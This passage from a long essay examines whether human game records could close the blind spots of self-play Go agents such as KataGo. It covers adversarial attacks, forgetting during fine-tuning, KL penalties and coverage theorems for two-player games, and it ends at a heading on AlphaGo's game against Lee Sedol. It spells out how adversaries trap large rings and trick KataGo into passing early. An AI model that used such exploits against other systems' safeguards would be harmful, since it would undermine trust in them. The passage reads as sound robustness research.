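Large rings are rare in human games too, yet people cope with them. Pelrine judged that the moves that would have saved KataGo's ring were trivial for any human of its normal strength, and that even someone who had played for a few months might have found them. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a follow-up study, describes the rings in later versions of the attack as easy for a human to navigate. These are the opinions of experts who knew what to look for, but the adversary's beginner-level rank on KGS supports them, because its opponents there were ordinary players who had presumably never practised against rings.

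So rarity alone does not explain the failure. People learn the definition of a liberty and can apply it to a shape they have never seen by counting each empty point next to the group once. KataGo's network had to learn something like that definition from examples, and its training hardly ever penalized errors on large rings.

This strengthens the case against human games in one respect. Game records contain only moves and results, so they leave out most of what people know about rings. Suppose a player notices the danger early, connects the ring to a safe group and wins. A policy network that sees enough games like this may learn the connecting move. A value network learns from them that the player with the ring tends to win, which is the mistake KataGo already makes. To learn that a ring can die, the value network needs games in which somebody let one die, and competent players rarely do.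 This is an inference from how such networks train, and nobody has tested it on human games with rings.

### Weaker players and more recent games

The argument depends on players being competent, and many are not. *Joe's Go Database* and AlphaGo's training set both leave out ordinary amateurs. Asia Business Daily notes that amateur games often end with margins of several tens of points and sometimes more than 100, so weaker players evidently carry on in lopsided positions and lose very large groups. Some of those groups are very likely rings. An archive that covers all ranks may therefore contain many more examples than one selected for quality, but there is no count to confirm this.

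Some indirect evidence suggests that weak play helps less than one might hope. Wang and colleagues tested their adversary against a very early version of KataGo throughout training. As the adversary got better at trapping large groups, it began to win less often against this weak version. The researchers think this happened because the early KataGo made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, and some of them happened to save the group. They compare this to human beginners, who also defend at random because they can't tell when a defence is needed. If beginners save their rings by accident, their games will contain fewer captured rings than their general weakness would suggest.

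Human games have also changed since the attack became known. One poster in the Online Go thread says people seemed to be using it on the Fox server. Such games between a person and a program contain the positions that were missing. But they exist because an adversary had already found the weakness, so a developer could not have relied on them beforehand.

Human games also lack some of KataGo's gaps. According to another page of the thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, when Wu adds positions to KataGo's training to fix blind spots, they usually come from professional games in which the human found a better move than KataGo did. Wang and colleagues mention one opening, Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, whose complications require unusual moves. Wu dealt with it by adding a large collection of variations to the training. Professionals play that opening because they think it is good, so it appears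 in their records, but they have no such reason to build a vulnerable ring.

### Pointless stones

The other half of the argument is about moves that are merely pointless. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that made practically no difference to who was winning, as judged by a KataGo search of 800 visits. They looked for cases where the extra stones made a network badly misjudge the winner or choose a losing move it would not have chosen without them. They tested four Go programs, including KataGo, and the table shows how often the attack succeeded on a game when the networks played without tree search.

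| Source of the games | Winner badly misjudged | Losing move chosen |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero against itself | 89% | 82% |
| AlphaGo Zero against AlphaGo Master | 95% | 94% |
| AlphaGo Master against human champions | 81% | 80% |
| LG Cup finals (professionals) | 95% | 96% |
| Asian TV Cup finals (professionals, fast games) | 95% | 88% |
| Amateur games on the Fox server | 94% | 87% |

The networks were about as easy to fool on positions near human games, including amateur games, as on positions near self-play games. The exception was the games between Master and the champions, which were harder to attack. Lan and colleagues suspect this was because those games were so one-sided. Most sources supplied only about 20 games, so small differences between them mean little.

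The bad positions are only a stone or two away from positions in human records, but they don't appear there because nobody wastes a move in that way. This fits the argument that human and self-play games have the same gaps, but doesn't prove it, because none of the networks was trained on these human games and then tested again. Wang and colleagues also consider the altered positions unrealistic, because the network's input includes the latest moves, which make it appear that the program itself has just played a strange move.

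### The passing attack

Before the cyclic attack, Wang and colleagues found a simpler one that gets KataGo to pass too early. The adversary secures one corner and scatters a few stones through the much larger area that KataGo controls, where they could not survive if play continued. KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. Under the automatic scoring rules, an empty area counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stones, so the scattered stones keep most of KataGo's territory from counting.

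This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, after training that took 0.13% of the computation used for KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, its estimated chance of winning was always above 99.5% and its predicted winning margin averaged about 134 points, but it was one move away from losing by about 86. A small search of 32 visits per move was enough to stop the adversary from winning. Wang and colleagues also stopped it completely with a rule that prevents KataGo from passing while it still has useful moves, and they trained the cyclic adversary against a version of KataGo with that rule.

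Lan and colleagues object that KataGo would have won under normal human scoring, which removes dead stones. Wang and colleagues reply that they had turned off KataGo's options for human-style play, so it lost under rules it had trained on. Both points are correct, and together they suggest why human games would be a poor remedy.

Human games often end on boards like these, and the player with the larger territory wins. A network trained on such records would learn that passing is normal here and that the side in KataGo's position wins. Human games would therefore cover the position, but with the wrong result for a program that has to play under automatic scoring. Training on them would probably leave the error in place, or even strengthen it. This is an inference from how human games end, and no experiment has tested it.

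The records are also unreliable about passes. Many games in *Joe's Go Database* lacked their final passes, and the compiler added them afterwards. Seeded starts might teach passing better, because a self-play game that began near the end of a human game would finish under the program's own scoring rules, so an early pass would lead to a loss.

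## The case that later self-play overwrites a human start

The first two views disagree about what human games contain. The third view is that their contents make little difference to the finished agent, because once self-play begins, the agent learns only from its own games. Its early games may resemble human games, but after millions more, the positions it reaches may have little to do with the people it first imitated. Any extra coverage from the human games would then fade unless the developer acts to preserve it.

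### How old games leave the training data

A self-play agent usually trains on a replay window, its store of recent games. According to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, AlphaZero's window started with a million positions from completely random games, and training used them up in fewer than 250 of its million steps. AlphaZero began to favour familiar openings only after about 25,000 steps, so it must have learned them from later games. Human games placed in the window at the start would have been used up just as quickly.

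A hypothetical example shows how this can affect coverage. Suppose a developer fills a window of 100,000 games with human games before self-play begins, and each iteration then replaces the 20,000 oldest games with new self-play games. Suppose also that a certain kind of position occurs in one human game in 1,000 but only one self-play game in 100,000.

| Iterations of self-play | Human games in the window | Human share | Expected games with the rare position |
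|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100% | 100 |
| 1 | 80,000 | 80% | 80.2 |
| 2 | 60,000 | 60% | 60.4 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 40% | 40.6 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 20% | 20.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 0% | 1 |

If each iteration adds G games to a window of W games, the human share after n iterations is 1 − nG/W until it reaches zero. The example gives human games a larger share of the window than they usually have, since in ordinary supervised pretraining they never enter it. A developer who permanently reserved a tenth of the window for human games would keep about eleven that contain the rare position.

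The example also assumes that self-play reaches the rare position at a fixed rate. A human start could raise that rate, because the agent's own games would at first resemble human ones. So even if the human games are gone after five iterations, they can influence the policy for longer. How much longer depends on how later self-play changes the weights.

A larger replay window keeps early games in training longer, but it also holds more outdated data. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes QZero, a Go agent that starts from random weights and trains without tree search. Its window first held 300 million moves, but Liu and Wang later halved it to reduce the amount of outdated data. Because they limit games to 722 moves, the smaller window still holds at least 200,000 games.

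QZero gets more out of an old game than AlphaGo Zero could. AlphaGo Zero stored the game's result and the search's recommendations, both of which came from the agent as it was when it played. QZero stores a position s, the move, any reward r and the next position s′. Whenever it trains on that move, it computes a fresh target,

y = r − V(s′)

where V(s′) is a current estimate of the next position's value to the opponent, and is zero if the game has ended. A developer could use the same method to keep human moves in the window without also copying the results of human games. Liu and Wang did not try this, and it would have a limit: if the network misjudges s′, the new target is wrong too.

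### AlphaGo Zero and the programs that learned from people

The AlphaGo Zero paper by Silver and colleagues compares two networks with the same architecture, one trained on human moves and the other by self-play. The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves, and the self-play network's first choice matched them in at most about half of positions. But the self-play network was better at predicting who won the professionals' games, and it was a much stronger player.

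So self-play taught the network to judge ordinary human positions without any human games, which is evidence against the idea that it needs them to cover such positions. However, an average over professional games is a poor measure of how well the network judges rare positions. On the scale from −1 to +1, the largest possible squared error is 4, so being completely wrong about one position in a thousand would add at most 0.004 to the network's average error, too little to notice.

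Neither of those networks had a human start, so comparing them can't show whether self-play overwrites one. AlphaGo Master, which did have a human start, is a closer case. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, report that after three days of training AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0, and that after 40 days it outperformed Master. Their chart puts Master's Elo rating, a measure of relative strength, at about 4,800, while Liu and Wang give 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero. A gap of nearly 400 points means the stronger side should win about nine games in ten.

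This result is some evidence against the third view. If self-play had completely overwritten Master's human start, Master and AlphaGo Zero should have ended up about equally strong, provided they were alike in every other way. Silver and Hassabis credit AlphaGo Zero's advantage to its no longer being "constrained by the limits of human knowledge", which implies that human games do lasting harm. But the gap in strength may come from Master's handcrafted features or from differences in the amount of training. A clean test would train two agents that differ only in their initial weights.

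Even that test would have to measure more than strength. A match between two strong agents reaches only positions that one of them would play into, and KataGo was already superhuman when a very weak player beat it with the cyclic attack. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites an argument by Zhou and Riis that agents like AlphaZero can learn to beat their opponents without learning to play perfectly.

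QZero's results have the same limitation, because it was rated on ordinary games against people, who were presumably not looking for blind spots. After five months of training on seven graphics processors, it settled at 5 dan on an online server when playing without search. Liu and Wang estimate that this is an Elo rating of 2,000 to 2,100, compared with about 2,200 for the original AlphaGo without search, so an agent can evidently come close to that level without a human start.

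### Forgetting during fine-tuning

Self-play after supervised pretraining is a form of reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, in which a pretrained network continues to learn from the results of its own actions. The network uses the same weights for every position, so adjusting them for the positions that now occur in training can make it worse at others. No error signal corrects this as long as those other positions don't occur in training.

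Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) studied how fine-tuning can erase a pretrained agent's skills in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*. They divide the states of a task into CLOSE states, which the agent meets from the start, and FAR states, which it reaches only after some learning on the CLOSE ones. If a pretrained agent is good at the FAR states but poor at the CLOSE ones, fine-tuning can destroy its skill at the FAR states before it reaches them. They call this a state coverage gap.

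In one experiment by Wołczyk and colleagues, a simulated robot had to hammer in a nail, push an object, remove a bolt from a wall and push an object around a wall, in that order. The pretrained policy could already do the last two tasks, but the robot forgot them while learning the first two, and ordinary fine-tuning did no better than training from scratch. After 100,000 steps, the success rate on the last task had fallen to zero. The network still gave some of the correct actions a high probability, but a little forgetting was enough to ruin a long sequence of actions. The robot later relearned the task in a different way. Versions that kept rehearsing the old skills completed all four tasks 80% of the time.

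They found the same pattern in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. They pretrained an agent on the rooms from Room 7 onwards and then fine-tuned it from the first room. Its success rate in Room 7 dropped while it was learning the earlier rooms. The rate began to recover when the agent reached Room 7 again, after about 20 million steps, but never returned to the pretrained level. They also report that forgetting occurs whatever the size of the network.

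Their experiment with NetHack, a dungeon game, is the closest to a human start, because the pretraining was pure imitation. The model learned from 115 billion steps of play by AutoAscend, a rule-based bot. Its small copying errors added up, so it rarely left the first level, though the bot often went much deeper. Ordinary fine-tuning then made the model play worse.

A network that imitates Go players could have this problem too. The original AlphaGo's human-trained network matched the human move 57% of the time, and it would have many chances to go wrong during a plan that takes forty moves. A human-started agent might then miss some human positions starting with its first self-play game, before it had forgotten anything.

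The comparison with video games could understate or overstate forgetting in Go. An agent that makes progress in a video game eventually returns to the states it has forgotten and can relearn them, whereas a Go agent that has stopped playing into a kind of position may never return to it, which would make the loss permanent. But most Go and chess positions have a lot in common, and practice in one opening helps with others. AlphaZero's good results in the French Defence, long after it had switched to other openings, suggest that such general skills survive. A skill needed only for one rare shape seems more likely to decay.

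Recent work on language models gives some reason to expect less forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning on a new task preserved earlier abilities considerably better than supervised training did, at similar final performance. Forgetting depended on how far the new policy had moved from the original one, and reinforcement learning tended to find solutions close to the original. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reached a similar result and traced it mainly to training on data the model had generated itself, as a self-play agent also does.

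But these studies compare two ways of adapting a model to a new task, while self-play continues until the agent is far stronger than the people it imitated. Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting grows with distance from the original policy. If that also holds for self-play, an agent that goes from imitating amateurs to superhuman play could forget much of what it learned from them.

Early losses in performance can have causes other than forgetting. *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (2025) attributes much of the initial drop to value estimates that are too high for states missing from the pretraining data, which lead the agent into those states. A value network trained on human games could make similar errors in positions that people seldom reach, and self-play would then have to correct errors that the human start introduced.

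### Penalising distance from the human policy

A developer can resist overwriting by adding a penalty to the training loss:

L(θ) = L_RL(θ) + λ · E_s [ D_KL( π_h(s) ‖ π_θ(s) ) ]

L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, π_h is the fixed human-trained policy, π_θ is the agent's current policy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. E_s is an average over states. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two policies are in one state:

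D_KL( π_h ‖ π_θ ) = Σₐ π_h(a|s) · log( π_h(a|s) / π_θ(a|s) )

Suppose people play one move 90% of the time and another 10%. If the agent plays the second move only 0.1% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37. At 0.01% it is about 0.60, and it keeps growing as the probability approaches zero, so the agent has to keep playing the less popular move some of the time. If the order of the policies were reversed, with π_θ first, dropping the second move altogether would give a divergence of only about 0.11, because that version mainly penalizes moves that people don't play.

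The choice of states in the average matters even more for coverage. Wołczyk and colleagues tested two versions. One takes the states from a stored sample of the pretraining data, so the agent keeps training on positions it no longer reaches. The other, called kickstarting, takes them from the agent's current play. Kickstarting gave the best overall score in NetHack, helping raise it from about 5,000 points to more than 10,000. But it had trouble preserving the model's skill at a puzzle level deep in the dungeon, because at first the agent's own games never reached that level. It failed completely on the robot tasks and in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

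For a Go agent, only the stored sample is certain to include positions that self-play has abandoned. Both versions protect the policy, but Wołczyk and colleagues deliberately did not protect the part of the agent that estimates value. An agent could therefore keep playing humanlike moves while its value network lost the ability to evaluate the resulting positions. They also warn that preserving a poor policy can stop the agent from improving.

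The penalty has worked with human data. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes a *Minecraft* agent that learned from videos of people playing. When its developers fine-tuned it without the penalty, it obtained only the early items, such as logs, planks and crafting tables. They think it lost later skills, such as making a wooden pickaxe, while practising the first ones. Agents for StarCraft and Diplomacy have also used similar penalties.

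*Retaining by Doing* found, by contrast, that the penalty was not the main reason language models forget less with reinforcement learning. The two findings are compatible if the relevant material comes up throughout a language model's fine-tuning, whereas the *Minecraft* agent could not practise making a pickaxe until it had gathered the ingredients.

Developers often let the penalty fade. In *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023), another *Minecraft* project, λ starts at 0.1 and shrinks by 0.1% per iteration, so it halves about every 700 iterations. This is meant to let the agent eventually find the best policy. In a long self-play run, a fading penalty would delay overwriting but not prevent it.

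Other remedies have similar limits. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a warm-up in which the pretrained agent collects data for a while before its weights change. For a human-started Go agent, this would fill the window with humanlike games, but newer games would eventually replace them. Continued imitation can even do harm if the original data are missing. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) reports that some policies trained this way during fine-tuning lost much of their variety. They proposed fewer different actions and explored a much smaller range of states, and their value estimates worsened as a result.

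### Early starts that leave a lasting mark

A supporter of human starts can accept all this and reply that the early games determine which later games the agent plays. An agent that begins with a certain style gets better at the positions that style produces, which makes it more likely to keep playing that way. The human games would then still affect its play after it had forgotten them.

AlphaZero offers some evidence that the effects of a human start could survive later self-play. Its four training runs differed only in their random starting points, yet after a million steps they still favored different replies in the Ruy Lopez. But the two replies were about equally good, so training put little pressure on the agents to switch. It would put much more pressure on a human habit that loses games.

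A human style that lasted through self-play might also be narrow. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* measures the variety of White's first moves in bits, where n bits correspond to 2ⁿ equally popular moves. Top-level human play at the end of the twentieth century had 1.87 bits, equivalent to between three and four moves. AlphaZero started at 4.32 bits, equivalent to all twenty legal moves, and still had between 2.76 and 3.02 bits, or about seven or eight moves, after a million training steps. Some of that variety comes from randomness its developers added. Even so, an agent that began by imitating grandmasters would start with less variety in its first moves than AlphaZero had after a million steps, and it would skip the early period of trying all twenty.

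The best evidence that an early advantage can outlast the replay window comes from a study that used no human data. In *Warm-Start AlphaZero Self-Play Search Enhancements*, Wang, Preuss and Plaat (2020) trained agents on 6-by-6 versions of Othello, Connect Four and Gobang, where players try to get four stones in a row. Because an untrained network gives the search almost random evaluations, they improved the search in the first five of 100 iterations with older methods, such as playing a position out at random to see who wins. Each iteration added 50 games, and the network trained on games from the latest 20 iterations.

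The warm-start games had all left the training window by iteration 25, but many warm-started agents were still stronger than the ordinary ones after iteration 100. In Gobang, the ordinary agents had an average Elo rating of about −100 and most of the warm-started ones were at about 50, a gap at which the stronger side should win about 70% of games. In Othello, random playouts alone made little difference, so the benefit depends on the game and the method. The study measured strength, not coverage. Its run was also very short, at 5,000 games on a small board, and the ordinary agents might have caught up with more training.

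The *Minecraft* agent shows that the choice of human data can determine what an agent later learns. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the model trained on all kinds of human play often failed to craft items, and fine-tuning it did not produce even the basic skills needed for a pickaxe. A version trained only on the first few minutes of human games didn't have this problem, because people consistently make crafting tables and simple tools in those minutes. Starting from human play can therefore lead an agent to skills it would otherwise miss, but the useful behaviour has to be common in the data.

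Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Search Teaches Style*, tested how much of an outside influence ends up in the weights. During self-play in Go and Gomoku, they used tactical rules to steer the search towards urgent moves, such as rescuing stones about to be captured. After 40 iterations they switched the rules off and measured how often the agent still found a forced defence. In Go it found one 33.8% of the time, against 0.6% for an agent trained without the rules. In Gomoku the figures were 26.3% and 13.8%. With the rules switched back on, both agents found almost every defence.

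The effect of the training therefore persisted in part, but it hardly carried over to new shapes. The advantage was 17.3 percentage points on patterns like those in training, but only 1.3 points on patterns with a different structure. This was also an easier test than one of a human start, because the rules were active until the end of training, while human games would be followed by millions of self-play games. If human games have a similar effect, they should help most with the shapes that people play often, and very little with large rings.

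## How much coverage a two-player game requires

The arguments so far don't establish how much coverage is enough. Researchers have studied this most closely in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded games and cannot play new ones. They have worked out fairly exactly what the collection must contain for the agent to be safe against every opponent. The requirement is much stricter for a two-player game than for an agent acting alone, and ordinary records of games played by people or programs are unlikely to meet it.

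### The coverage ratio

Let μ(s, a) be how often action a in position s occurs in the data, and let d^π(s, a) be how often it would occur if the agent followed policy π. The coverage ratio of π is

C(π) = max over all s and a of d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a)

A ratio of 50 means that π makes some move 50 times as often as it appears in the data. If π makes a move that never appears in the data, the ratio is infinite. A position can be very rare in the data without raising the ratio if π also rarely reaches it.

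Data covering one good policy can be enough for an agent acting alone. Suppose a delivery robot has extensive records of a good route across a city and knows nothing about the other streets. It can rate each route by the worst outcome consistent with its data, a principle known as pessimism. The known route then gets a high rating and any route with unknown streets gets a low one, so the robot takes the known route or another that its data support equally well. Its ignorance of the other streets does no harm because nobody can force it to use them, whereas an opponent in a game can force an agent into positions that its data don't cover.

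### Covering perfect play is not enough

In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other side's loss. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing only its own. In Go or chess, perfect play by both sides is an equilibrium. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, proved that data covering an equilibrium is not enough to learn one.

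The condition they arrived at is unilateral coverage: the data must cover each side's equilibrium strategy against every strategy the other side could use, good or bad. If π₁* and π₂* are the equilibrium strategies, the relevant ratio is

C* = max { d^(π₁*, π₂)(s, a) / μ(s, a), d^(π₁, π₂*)(s, a) / μ(s, a) }

where the maximum runs over all positions, all moves and all strategies π₁ and π₂. (If there are several equilibria, the one with the smallest ratio counts.) The data need not cover positions that arise only when both sides depart from equilibrium. Unilateral coverage is therefore weaker than uniform coverage, which requires every move in every position and which, according to *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), is rarely possible in practice.

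The proof uses two tiny games that differ in one payoff. Player A picks a row and wants a high payoff, while player B picks a column and wants a low one.

| | B plays b₁ | B plays b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A plays a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| A plays a₂ | 0 in game 1, 1 in game 2 | 0.75 |

In game 1 the equilibrium is a₁ and b₁, because A would drop to 0 by switching and B would concede 0.5 by switching. In game 2 it is a₂ and b₂. Suppose the data contain every combination except a₂ with b₁, each equally often. Whichever game is being played, the data include its equilibrium and one of the two unilateral departures from it. But they fit both games equally well, so collecting more of the same data would not show which game is being played.

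Cui and Du measure failure by the gap, the amount A could gain by replying perfectly to B's learned strategy plus the amount B could gain by replying perfectly to A's. Whatever mixture of moves an algorithm chooses, its gaps in the two games add up to at least 0.5, so the gap is at least 0.25 in one of them. They conclude that no weaker coverage condition is enough in general.

The example also works when players take turns, as in Go and chess. If A moves first and B replies as well as possible, a₁ is worth 0.25 in both games, while a₂ is worth 0 in one and 0.75 in the other. To choose sensibly, A needs to know what happens after a reply that never appears in the data.

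Unilateral coverage is also sufficient. In Cui and Du's algorithm, A relies on a low estimate of each position's value to A, and B relies on a high one, so both are pessimistic about what they have not seen. In a turn-based game with S positions and H moves, the gap after n recorded games is at most about √(C*SH³/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. If C* is 100 times as large, the same guarantee takes 100 times as many games.

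If a self-play agent played almost perfectly, its games would cover little beyond equilibrium play, apart from positions reached through deliberate randomness. Adding human games helps to the extent that they include good responses to bad play.

### A small game with an odd move

Suppose the opponent moves first and can play a normal move or an odd one. The normal move leads to a draw, worth 0. The agent can answer the odd move with X, which wins (+1), or Y, which loses (−1). With perfect play, the opponent chooses the normal move because the agent would answer the odd one with X.

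Now suppose the agent trains on self-play games in which the odd move occurs once in a million games, and X is the answer half the time. The normal move occurs in almost every game, so the coverage ratio of the equilibrium is barely above 1. But if an opponent always plays the odd move and the agent always answers X, that combination occurs in every one of their games and in only one training game in two million, so C* is about two million. An agent that always answered Y would lose one training game in a million, which would hardly affect its average error, but an opponent who noticed could win every game by playing the odd move.

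Suppose next that human games replace a tenth of the training data. The table shows how much this helps, depending on what people do.

| What the human games contain | Coverage ratio C* |
|---|---|
| No odd moves | 2.2 million |
| An odd move in one game in 1,000, always answered with Y | 2.2 million |
| An odd move in one game in 1,000, answered with X half the time | 20,000 |
| An odd move in one game in 1,000, always answered with X | 10,000 |

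If people avoid the odd move too, their games make coverage slightly worse, because they replace self-play games that occasionally contained it. If people play the odd move but always answer it badly, an agent that imitates them learns the losing answer. However, a value network can still learn from those games that the odd move is dangerous. The opponent's side would then try it more often in later self-play, and the agent might discover X.

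If people always answer with X, the data satisfy unilateral coverage without any examples of Y. A pessimistic agent trained on data in which X wins will avoid answers that are missing from the data. The value network of an ordinary self-play agent doesn't penalize unfamiliar positions, so it may rate the position after Y as safe until its training includes games that Y loses. Human Go games in which competent players save their large rings pose this problem, because they don't show the rings being lost.

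The three uses of human games affect coverage very differently. Using them to set the initial weights changes the agent's first answers and how often its own games contain the odd move. If that rate later falls back to one in a million, C* returns to about two million. Keeping the human games in the training data gives the ratios in the table. With seeded starts, a developer could begin 1% of self-play games just after the odd move. If the agent then tried each answer half the time, the ratio would be about 200, and no human would have to know the right answer.

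Real attacks take more than one move. If an opponent's plan is as unlikely as the ten-move line described earlier, which self-play reaches about once in ten trillion games, the ratio is at least ten trillion. Because that ratio is finite, the data formally cover the plan, but no realistic collection of games would contain it often enough.

### Imitating perfect players

Supervised pretraining copies moves, so theorems about imitation are relevant too. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that sees only games between players at equilibrium. It constructs a game in which the learner remains exploitable even if it has unlimited data and knows how every move changes the position. The learner can reproduce the players' games perfectly without learning what to do in positions they never reached. An agent imitating an expert at a single-player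 task doesn't have this problem, because it can stay in situations the expert encountered.

*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-state game that is closer to the odd-move game. From the starting state, player 2 can move to a harmless state worth nothing to either side, or to one where player 1 wins 1 point on average if both play well. Moving to the second state is a mistake against an expert, so the experts' games never reach it. The same move can work against a learner who has only watched those games, because the learner has to guess how to play afterwards. Data that covers every sensible departure from equilibrium can therefore still be insufficient. KataGo's adversary made a similar choice when it adopted a plan that loses to amateurs.

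They also tested imitation in a two-player race to a corner of a 3-by-3 board. The imitator remained exploitable however much expert data it received. Mixing the play of several equilibria into the data reduced its exploitability but didn't eliminate it. This gives some support to the idea that variety among good players helps only up to a point.

Letting the learner ask the expert for moves in new positions did work. The learner first explores widely against an expert, collecting the expert's answers to strange play as well as good play. Halving the remaining gap takes about four times as many answers, compared with 256 times under the earlier method's guarantee. A developer can't query an archive of human games in this way, but could ask a strong player to analyse odd positions.

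*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) shows that a learner copying experts recovers the equilibrium if the experts' games reach every state and the learner reproduces both the states and the actions exactly. If some states are missing, even exact reproduction can leave the learner highly exploitable. The paper also proves a better guarantee for experts whose strategy is best whatever the other players do.

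All these theorems assume perfect experts, but human players make mistakes. Those mistakes should widen coverage, because a bad move by one player forces the other to respond to it. An archive that includes weaker players could therefore cover more of what an opponent might try than an archive of perfect games would, though its answers would be less reliable.

### Choosing where games begin

In their theoretical work on starting positions, *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) showed how an agent can collect less of the data it needs as it learns. In one example, an agent moves between two states and at first spends 20% of its time in the second. As it learns to collect a reward in the first state, it visits the second less and less, until it spends as little as one ten-millionth of its time there. Learning then stalls for a very long time,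 because the agent has to visit the second state to find a better policy.

Their remedy is to start some episodes elsewhere. Let ρ be the distribution of starting positions used in training, and π* an optimal policy playing from the normal start. When their algorithm stops, the agent falls short of the optimal policy by at most

ε / (1 − γ)² × max over all s of d^π*(s) / ρ(s)

Here ε is an upper bound on how much the agent could still gain on average by changing its moves in the positions it reaches from ρ. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The last factor, a coverage ratio for starting positions, is large if the optimal policy often visits positions where training seldom begins. In that case, the loss can be large even when the average error is small. Kakade and Langford suggest choosing ρ from prior knowledge of where an optimal policy tends to go. Human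 games are an obvious source of such knowledge. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) describes imitation methods that start the learner from states in expert demonstrations.

The bound applies to a single agent. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a two-player version, which uses the worst ratio for each player when the other plays its best reply. Starting positions therefore have to include those that a well-informed opponent would aim for. Human games may provide useful starting positions for most of the game, but this ratio can still be very large if people never reach the positions where the agent is weak.

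*Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) extends the idea to self-play. Each game starts from a recorded state with probability β and from the normal start otherwise, and the agent receives a signal indicating which. With the same amount of computation, this method produced substantially less exploitable agents. The benchmarks were hidden-information games simple enough to analyse mathematically, so the result supports starting from recorded states in principle but does not show how much human positions would help in Go.

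### Combining recorded games with new ones

A human-started agent has both recorded data and the ability to play new games. *Hybrid RL* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) analyses this combination for a single agent and proves that, under certain assumptions, the agent can do about as well as any policy the recorded data cover.

New experience helps an agent correct estimates that are too high. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can go from A to B, where every action earns a reward, or to C, where only one of two actions does. The records cover A and B but not C. An agent that learns only from the records may go to C and choose the wrong action. If it can also act for itself, it goes there, gets no reward and corrects its estimate.

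The guarantee depends on using the recorded data throughout training. Song and colleagues give the recorded data about as much weight as all the new data. They warn that if an agent starts from recorded data and then switches to new experience, as the original AlphaGo's self-play policy did, it may forget what it learned from the recorded data.

They also found that not all the records need to be good. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, their agent learned from 100,000 recorded steps. In one test, half of the steps came from an expert and half from random play. Pure imitation failed completely on that mixture, but the hybrid agent still learned. This is encouraging for developers who want to keep weaker players' games.

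But a video game, unlike an opponent, does not search for the player's weaknesses. When an agent acting alone goes to C, it finds out what is there. In self-play, the odd move appears only if the agent playing the opponent's side chooses it, so new games may never test the agent's answer. Song and colleagues' guarantee therefore doesn't carry over to a Go agent trained first on human games without some further reason to expect self-play to find the missing moves.

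Recent work on games keeps the stricter condition, unilateral coverage. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) uses self-play to compute an equilibrium from recorded data that meets this condition, with a penalty on the strategies that makes learning more stable. With n samples, the error falls in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, so 100 times as much data reduces it 100-fold instead of tenfold. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) removes the need for pessimistic estimates in a similar setting but still requires unilateral coverage. *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (2026) extends the condition to games where players have private information.

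### How far the guarantees apply to Go and chess

The impossibility results are worst-case results. They show that no algorithm can solve certain games without the right data, but they don't show that every gap in coverage produces a blind spot. The learner in Cui and Du's proof also has no access to the missing payoff, whereas a Go program has the rules and could, with unlimited computation, work out the result of any position without data. It needs examples because its network and search can't do this in practice.

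The positive guarantees are just as hard to apply directly. Cui and Du's bound grows with the number of positions, and Go has too many for the bound to be useful with a few million games. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats full unilateral coverage as infeasible in large games. Its method looks for strategies that seem hard to exploit and favors the ones among them that the data support best. This lowers the risk that a strategy fails against an unfamiliar reply but cannot eliminate it.

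A network can do better than the ratios suggest because it learns features that many positions share. *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration* (2022) replaces the coverage ratio with a measure of how well the data cover the relevant features, and Song and colleagues note that such a measure can be finite even when the coverage ratio is infinite. In the small game, an agent might answer the odd move correctly without having seen it, if the position resembled others in which X was right.

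The same resemblance can mislead the network. If an unusual position looks like thousands of others where a different answer was right, every additional ordinary game strengthens the mistake. Wu explains KataGo's misjudgment of large rings of stones this way. The agent then needs examples that contradict the usual pattern, and a large archive of human games will help only if it contains enough of them.

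## How agents built on human games have failed

If human games supplied the coverage that self-play lacks, agents that learned from them should have fewer blind spots than agents that did not. The original AlphaGo is the best-documented case, because its developers used human games in several ways and have spoken openly about its errors. It had serious blind spots, and it lost a game to Lee Sedol because of one of them. People have also used the cyclic attack to beat Go programs other than KataGo, which provides some further evidence, but most of those programs learned without human games, and the developers of the others have published little about their training.

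### The fourth game against Lee Sedol

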